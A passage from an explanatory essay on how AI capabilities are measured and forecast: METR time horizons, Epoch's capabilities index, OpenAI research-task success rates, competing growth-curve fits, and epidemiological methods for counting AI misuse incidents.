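A smooth score is better for forecasting because it starts to change before the all-or-nothing score jumps. The all-or-nothing score can still matter more in practice, since someone who needs a correct sum has little use for an answer with four of its five digits right.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed replacing the percentage with a length of time. METR, where they did the work, first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. For most tasks it pays people to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results in which the probability of success depends on the logarithm of the task's length *t*:

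$$p = s\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big).$$

When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate requires $\beta(\ln h - \ln t) = \ln 4$, which gives

$$t_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 71 minutes. Two horizons quoted for the same model can therefore differ by a factor of ten because they use different success rates.

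METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic axis against the models' release dates, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. The scale has no upper limit and extends low enough to include GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds.

The hours measure a task's difficulty, and models usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes by the original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

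The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lee puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 4 minutes and o1, from December 2024, at 40, so much of that increase probably took relatively little improvement in capability. Progress nevertheless continued, and fourteen months after o1, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

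### When models outgrow the tasks

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and the models' attempts and refitting the curve. When a model fails many long tasks, those failures limit how high its estimated horizon can be. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its failures did little to set an upper limit. The ceiling effect that would flatten an ordinary score therefore widens the margin of error here. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

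METR is least certain about the lengths of its longest tasks. Its January 2026 set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The other lengths were estimates. METR later found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are disproportionately likely to be too high, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models.

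The choice of curve also affects the estimate. When METR's analyst counted Claude Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few odd failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut the 50% horizon even more, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

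In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and an experienced programmer might not agree to do it.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year. The old 16-hour limit applies to the earlier set of tasks, but the new figures still rely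 on tasks that few people are likely to have completed while being timed.

Models did worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. But on a graded scale, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A count of useful evaluations would have stayed at zero and missed this improvement.

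### One ability score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) takes another route and combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses an item-response model, a method that examiners developed to compare people who sat different tests. Each AI model has a single hidden ability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope *a*, and the expected score is

$$p = s\big(a(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})\big).$$

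The fit estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores. No model has to take every test, as long as enough models have taken overlapping ones.

Suppose that *a* is 1 for two benchmarks and a model scores 95% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. Rearranging the formula gives $\text{ability} - \text{difficulty} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the model's ability is 2.9 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.4 below the hard one's. The hard test is therefore 4.3 units harder. If a newer model scores 60% on the hard test, its ability is 1.8 units higher than the first model's. The same gain would raise the easy test score only from 95% to about 99%. Old benchmarks therefore become nearly useless for measuring new models, but they still help place new and old models on the same scale.

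METR's formula has the same form, with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty. METR measures difficulty by the time a person needs to do a task, which gives its scale a meaningful unit. Epoch instead infers difficulty from the models' scores, which lets it use almost any benchmark but makes the unit arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty, or doubling them all and halving every *a*, would leave the predicted scores unchanged.

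A straight line on such a scale is therefore hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about AI speeding up or stalling need an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability qualifies. This is a good objection to saying that AI became "twice as capable", but a weaker one to a narrower forecast, such as the length of software task a model will complete next year, because that forecast does not depend on what a unit of general ability means.

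Among the models METR has measured, the ECI and time horizons rise together, with about five ECI points corresponding to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Forecasters use this rule to estimate horizons for models that METR has not tested. But both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so they could be wrong in the same way.

### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeeded at tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.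 TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

These success rates are far below what METR's chart suggests for models that can supposedly finish a week's work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the charts are badly misleading about real work. By Naam's calculation, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and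 October than predicted by the METR trend or by *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

Part of the gap comes from whose hours METR counts. METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need a fraction of that time. Naam cites estimates that this difference is up to tenfold, which would reduce the gaps to about three- and fourfold. The remaining gap is not very surprising, since METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's tasks rarely punish mistakes and never involve working with others. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace workers. That goes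 too far if it means ignoring the trend, but it is a good reason not to take the hours literally.

A wrong level need not mean a wrong trend. If every horizon is too long by a factor *c*, then

$$\ln(ch) = \ln c + \ln h,$$

and the whole line moves up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The exception would be an error that grows with task length. If METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, for example, the slope would be wrong as well, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

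So the difference between newcomers and insiders addresses Naam's point about level but not the one about growth. If real-work horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would equal about 18 months of progress. If they grow much more slowly, the gap keeps widening.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check, which treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draws METR's curve through their success rates. The 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. This appears to support Naam, but the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the two groups and are extremely sensitive to small changes in the data. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for that month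 would have been under 6 minutes, and it would have nearly tripled by October. Naam had more detailed data than these four percentages, but four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate.

The tasks also changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Such changes could raise the success rate if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more suitable work, or lower it if they come to trust agents and delegate harder work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, describes researchers assigning more complex tasks over time. It also notes that more than half of the successful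 four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, so a task can count as a success even if the agent needed help.

Naam gives strong reasons not to read a one-week horizon as a week of an experienced researcher's work. The case for slower growth in horizons is weaker because the period is short and the mix of tasks kept changing. An AI company could test for slower growth much better by giving each new model the same sample of the company's past research tasks and keeping those tasks out of training.

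## Which growth curve fits AI capabilities

Researchers have fitted three different curves to much the same AI test results. METR's is an exponential with a constant doubling time. A team at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a sigmoid that had already passed its inflection point, and Epoch AI found that progress had sped up. The three curves are nearly the same for past results but lead to very different forecasts. Models released in 2026 have since scored far above the ceiling of the simplest sigmoid.

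### Steady exponential growth

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper that introduced time horizons, fitted an exponential to the horizons of 12 leading models from 2019 to early 2025. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240). The exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, has only two parameters and explained at least 96% of the variation. Linear and hyperbolic curves both fitted poorly.

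The slope of that line is more certain than any single point on it, because choosing unusually easy or hard tasks would shift every model's horizon in the same direction. The trend was also similar on messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points on both the tidier and the messier half of the tasks.

Fithian's reanalysis dropped METR's simple assumption about how a task's difficulty rises with the time humans take to complete it. After rescaling, its estimates of each model's ability still matched METR's horizons almost exactly. This further supports the straight line by showing that it does not depend on that assumption, although both analyses use the same tasks.

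Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a central estimate of mid-2029. They noticed that o3 lay significantly above the line. If the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 continued, the one-month horizon would probably arrive in 2027 or earlier, but they had little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

METR's larger task set of January 2026, called Time Horizon 1.1, strengthened the case for a faster recent trend. It lowered the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. These changes account for the shorter doubling time since 2023. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 did not change, but METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

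An exponential has the same doubling time over any period, but METR's estimate falls from 196 days for models since 2019 to 89 days for those since 2024. Some of the difference may be noise, because the later periods contain few models, but the pattern fits an exponential that sped up around 2024 better than one that has grown at a constant rate since 2019.

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign that growth in horizons is slowing, and early data cannot determine where the ceiling is, which is the identifiability problem. This problem is a good reason not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, but it does not show that the ceiling is far away. Kwa and colleagues accept this and call it "essentially impossible" to predict when or whether horizons will plateau.

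### A sigmoid past its inflection point

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 preprint, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that the slowdown had already begun. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's original time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, five months before the data ended.

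The data at the time gave good reason to suspect a slowdown. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from about 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling about every 100 days. It then took seven months to reach 173 minutes with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a doubling time of about eight months. But the measurements were very imprecise. The confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so the model could have been well above the earlier trend or no better than o3.

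The fit also depends on the error measure. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by 20% counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, apparently in minutes. A 20% miss is then about 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but one minute for the first GPT-4. After squaring, the miss on the newer model counts about a thousand times as much.

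If a curve missed every model by the same percentage, the four newest would contribute about 90% of the total squared error. The fit therefore depends mostly on o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the growth from two seconds to several minutes barely affects it. Giving recent models extra weight can make sense when the trend is changing, but the measurements for these four also had the largest errors in minutes, so the method relied most on the least precise data.

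By this measure, the sigmoid fits the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. The square roots give typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. However, METR never tried to minimise that error, and the sigmoid has three parameters to the exponential's two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they scored each curve on the data used to fit it. They say they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they still considered continued exponential growth plausible.

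### Two sigmoids multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. They divided a model's capability into two parts. Base ability comes mainly from the size of the model and the data it learns from. Reasoning comes from extra training to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The horizon is

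$$h = \gamma_1\,b\,(1 + \gamma_2\,r),$$

where *b* is base ability and *r* is reasoning. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and *r* is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the overall scale and how much reasoning adds. The two parts multiply because reasoning is worth more in a model that already knows a lot.

The fitted curves have their inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability was already levelling off when reasoning arrived and kept overall growth going. Once reasoning also levelled off, overall growth would soon end unless researchers found another multiplier.

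A theorem in the paper describes a simplified version with *k* technologies, whose inflection points are spaced a constant time α apart:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If α is at least 2, the product grows like $e^{kx}$ at the start. Between the first and last inflection points it keeps growing, roughly as

$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right).$$

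After its last inflection point, the curve has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple from there.

The growth rate shows why. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{dx}\ln f = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(i\alpha - x).$$

Each technology adds almost 1 to the growth rate long before its inflection point and almost nothing long after it. With three technologies, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. If the product doubles every four months at first, it later doubles every six months, then every twelve, and then stops growing.

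A long record of growth is therefore weak evidence that growth will continue, because it may depend on one remaining technology that is about to level off. But the theorem does not produce a steady exponential or the faster growth METR measured after 2023. In the simplified version, the growth rate can only fall. In the formula with base ability and reasoning, growth can accelerate because of the 1 inside the brackets. While *r* is small, reasoning adds almost nothing to the horizon, but as *r* grows, reasoning adds a burst of growth. The theorem supports the general idea of staggered technologies better than it supports the team's account of METR's data.

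### Testing the sigmoids against later models

The paper does not state the ceiling of its single sigmoid, but it is easy to estimate because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's original horizons were 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July. The curve should therefore have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes. An error of 10 minutes at the inflection point would change the ceiling by only 20 minutes.

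Most of the later measurements use METR's new task set, which gives longer horizons for recent models. The increase was 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, 29% for o3 and 55% for GPT-5. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the largest of these, which favors the sigmoid, puts it at about 310 minutes, or just over five hours. The table compares each later model with the ceiling for the task set used to measure it. The Mythos Preview figures are for an early version of the model and come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

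| Model | Tasks | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Horizon divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | old | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | new | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | new | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | new | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | at least 3.1 |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends well below the ceiling, so that model alone could not settle the question. METR had published its horizon on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, but the team's data stopped at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the preprint's date. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the generous ceiling, although the bottom of its interval only just reaches that ceiling. For Mythos Preview, even the bottom of the interval is more than one and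 a half times the ceiling. The ceiling, at about five hours, is also far below the 16-hour limit on METR's reliable measurements.

The single sigmoid therefore failed within three months of the preprint. Like most sigmoid forecasts that fail, it placed the slowdown close to the forecast date and set the ceiling too low. A conference version, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a more confident title and repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed.

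The model with two sigmoids is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, but it still implies a rough upper limit on the horizon. Reasoning is at half its final level at its inflection point, so its remaining growth can at most double the horizon. Extending the exponential from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to June 2026 gives a horizon of about six hours. If base ability had nearly levelled off by then, the horizon could reach at most about 12 hours, or 18 with the generous adjustment for new tasks. METR's November 2026 update found that recent models could complete tasks lasting about a working week, roughly twice the 18-hour limit. This is evidence against the fitted curve, though weaker than the evidence against the single sigmoid, because METR had changed its tasks again.

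Ge and colleagues could reply that a new breakthrough arrived, since they said only that growth would level off without one. That reply is consistent with their theory but makes it hard to refute, because a plateau would count as confirmation and continued growth could always be attributed to another sigmoid. To test the theory, someone would have to specify in advance what counts as a breakthrough and which existing technology is nearing its limits. The broader warning that a plateau could come with little notice still holds.

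The exponential can be tested on the same models. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on the new tasks in August 2025. By the time Mythos Preview appeared eight months later, exponential growth would have raised the horizon to about 8 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 13 hours with 131 days, and 24 hours with 89 days. Mythos Preview's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours is consistent with the two faster rates and just excludes the slowest. This is a weak test of the exact rate because it starts from a single model, whose own horizon could have been anywhere from two to eight hours.

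Some people who help measure AI capabilities also underestimated them. In the 2026 post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member dropped a forecast that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. The new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours on software tasks like METR's.

If fitted curves cannot say when growth will slow, one alternative is to use only the age of the trend. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes this for people who do not trust any detailed model of AI progress. It uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version used there, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a probability of

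$$\frac{t}{a+t}$$

of ending within the next *t* years. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, it was about seven years old in 2026, and the chance of its ending within two years was 2/9, or 22%.

The answer depends on which trend one means. The faster growth in time horizons began around 2024, so it was about two years old, and the same formula gives a chance of about one half that this pace ends within two years. Lindy's law is useful against the assumption that a trend must be about to change just because someone is looking at it. But it can't replace knowledge of what is driving the growth, such as how long companies can keep adding computing power.

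### Evidence that progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, combined results from several mathematics tests, and combined results from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. On these scales, a straight line means steady progress. For METR's data, a straight line means a constant doubling time, and an upward bend means superexponential growth, in which the doubling time gets shorter.

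Epoch AI compared eight candidates: a single straight line, a straight line with a possible break, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, four curves that bend smoothly upward, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. It scored each candidate on data not used to fit it, to avoid favouring curves with more parameters.

Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation. For METR's time horizons, it first fitted each curve only to the models available up to January 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. It then added the next model, refitted every curve and predicted again, repeating this through the rest of the data. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each fit. A flexible curve that follows random bumps in the early data will predict later models badly and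 so score worse on this test. The University of Pennsylvania team's comparison could not penalize a curve in this way.

Epoch AI repeated the test with four ways of selecting models, since companies that release models more often can seem to be progressing faster. It also checked whether leaving out a single observation, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve won. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these reruns counted as one of the best.

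Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. For METR's horizons, the steeper line means a doubling time one-half to one-third as long.

The jump and the steeper slope affect a forecast differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. That rise of about 18 points a year includes the switch from non-reasoning to reasoning models, so anyone who extends that rate assumes that similar jumps will keep coming. A forecast based only on the slope among reasoning models does not need that assumption.

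The pair of lines also relies on hindsight. The ECI test starts with data up to June 2024, three months before the first reasoning model appeared. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models then, or known that they would need a separate one. The result is good evidence about what happened after 2024, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could have predicted the acceleration.

It also does not show that reasoning caused all of the acceleration. Around the time companies began training models to write out their reasoning, they also greatly increased the computing power models use while answering and the amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Epoch AI says its labels cannot separate these changes. In a forum comment, Korenblit reported fitting a line with one break to METR's data and finding the break in early 2024, months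 before o1-preview. That line fit barely better than an unbroken one, so it only weakly suggests that the acceleration started earlier.

Part of the speed-up in METR's horizons may also come from the tasks. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, and leading models passed through that range mostly in 2023 and 2024. This cannot explain the whole acceleration, because the ECI and the mathematics index also accelerated, and neither uses human completion times.

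WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line, with no acceleration, predicted its scores best. In this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on these conditions. The data also include only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change of pace.

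The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately tried to improve their models at them. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. WeirdML is weak evidence for this explanation, since a computer marks its answers too. Its result suggests that progress also depends on whether companies train models for the particular way a test is set up.

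### A steeper line or a hyperbola

Although the pair of straight lines did best overall, several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well on each measure. They are hard to tell apart because any smooth curve looks like a parabola over a short enough period:

$$y \approx a + bt + ct^2.$$

A few years of noisy data may be enough to show that *c* is positive and progress is speeding up. Telling a quadratic from an exponential or a hyperbola requires estimating how *c* changes, which takes a longer run of data or more precise measurements.

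The table gives an invented example in which a time horizon grows for three years. Its figures are total doublings since the start. In one version, the time horizon follows a straight line on a logarithmic axis, doubling every seven and a half months, and after 18 months switches to a line 2.3 times as steep. The other versions follow a quadratic and a hyperbola on the same axis.

| Year | Steeper straight line | Quadratic | Hyperbola |
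|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 19.3 | 40.0 |
| 6 | 19.2 | 26.7 | infinite |

During the first three years, the predicted horizons never differ by more than about a third, which is much less than the width of METR's confidence intervals for single models. Over the next two years, the horizon grows about 180-fold on the straight line, 2,500-fold on the quadratic and four-billion-fold on the hyperbola. A year later, the hyperbola has no finite value.

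A step to a steeper line in 2024 would mean that a new method raised the pace of progress once, and that growth will stay at the new pace until the method runs out or another replaces it. A hyperbola would mean that progress keeps making further progress easier, for example because AI speeds up its own development, so the pace keeps rising. Someone could accept all of Epoch AI's evidence of acceleration and still expect no further acceleration.

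Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a more detailed statistical model of METR's results and found the same problem. A straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling all fitted about equally well. Moss then used the curves to forecast when the horizon would reach 125 years, an extreme level that some forecasters associate with fully automated programming. The average date was July 2032 for the straight line and December 2029 for the quadratic, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reached that level. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so they gave almost no information about when that date might be.

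One argument for expecting superexponential growth does not depend on any of these fits. An AI that could do every task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before such an AI existed. METR (2026) calls this a good argument but notes that there is little data on how the growth would speed up. The argument also depends on such an AI being built, and it is consistent with the speed-up beginning next year or decades from now.

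New measurements could soon separate the extreme cases. In the invented example, the steeper line adds 3.7 doublings in the fourth year and the hyperbola adds 8, a difference large enough to see even with METR's wide intervals. Forecasters can therefore watch whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days, and the figure reported with its November update was about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The two estimates come from different task sets, so they do not show that growth has slowed. But if growth were following a hyperbola close to its end date, the doubling time should have been much shorter by then, and there is no sign of that in these figures.

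## What counts of AI misuse can and cannot show

Most public evidence of AI misuse consists of counts of reported incidents. These counts can double for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI has become.

### Three ways to double a count

The steps between an attempt at misuse and a public report reduce to three factors, which also fit accidents:

$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{share reported}.$$

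Exposure is the amount of use or deployment in which incidents could occur, such as miles driven or images generated. The harm rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, so exposure times the harm rate gives the number of real incidents. The table shows a hypothetical image generator that some people use for blackmail.

| What changes | Images a month | Incidents per million images | Real incidents | Share reported | Reports |
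|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Use doubles | 20 million | 20 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Harm rate doubles | 10 million | 40 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Share reported doubles | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

Reports of misuse can double for several reasons. If use doubles, there are twice as many victims, but each image is no more likely to do harm. If the harm rate doubles, something about the tool or its users has changed, perhaps because someone found a way around a safeguard. If the share of cases reported doubles, the number of victims stays the same. Reports also double if all three factors rise by about 26%. The count is the same in each case, so a forecaster needs independent measurements of two factors to work out the third.

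Exposure is harder to define for misuse than for accidents. Every mile a self-driving car travels could end in a crash, but most people who use an image generator would never blackmail anyone. If the number of honest users doubles and the number of blackmailers stays the same, the harm per image falls by about half even though nobody is safer. The best denominator would be the amount of use by people who intend harm, which is almost impossible to measure.

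### Phases borrowed from public health

Epidemiologists have long worked with case counts distorted by late reports, changes in testing and bursts of publicity. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied epidemiological methods to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn mainly from the news. The database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. They tried to determine which of six phases a type of incident had reached, rather than estimate the exact risk.

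| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and very uncommon for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
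| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and minor because controls work |

An incident type can also return to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working. Abraham and colleagues intend the phases to guide policy. They suggest that governments only need to monitor incidents during the first two phases, but should investigate immediately when incidents are expanding rapidly or have become endemic without controls.

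Before assigning a phase, they correct the counts in three ways. The first is for delay, because some incidents reach the news months after they happen. If only a fifth of incidents are usually reported in their first month, a count of 2 for the latest month becomes an estimate of 10. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), the correction multiplies the latest month's count by at most five.

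The second correction divides incidents by a measure of exposure. The third removes the effect of media attention, measured by how often people search for "deepfake" on Google. It estimates how much incident counts rise with searches and subtracts that amount. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. This correction can also remove real growth, because people search for deepfakes more often when there are more of them.

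### Self-driving cars as a check

Abraham and colleagues first tried the method on self-driving cars. Crashes are accidents rather than misuse, but they have a mandatory record to compare with the news, which no misuse series has. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year.

The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57% of the months had none. The researchers assigned a phase to each month based on how far the count was from its average and whether it had been rising over three months. They did the same for California's collision reports and compared the two sets of phases from January 2019 on.

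The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.062.$$

Slow reporting does not explain the mismatch. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, and it rose only to 0.20 when the researchers allowed for a two-month delay in news coverage.

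Part of the disagreement was unavoidable. The news series had no incidents in 54% of the months compared, while California recorded at least one collision in every month, so the phases could have matched in at most 46% of months. The news series also included incidents outside California and Teslas with a human driver in charge, which California's record did not cover. News reports would therefore track a mandatory record of the same events better than the kappa of 0.062 suggests.

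A count based on news reports can even rise while incidents fall. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the news-based count rose slightly because the suspension itself attracted coverage.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents involving autonomous cars, and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was flat while the rate per mile fell slightly, so Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to more driving rather than more dangerous cars. That is plausible, but the fall was small enough to be chance, and some of the incidents happened outside California, where the miles were not counted.

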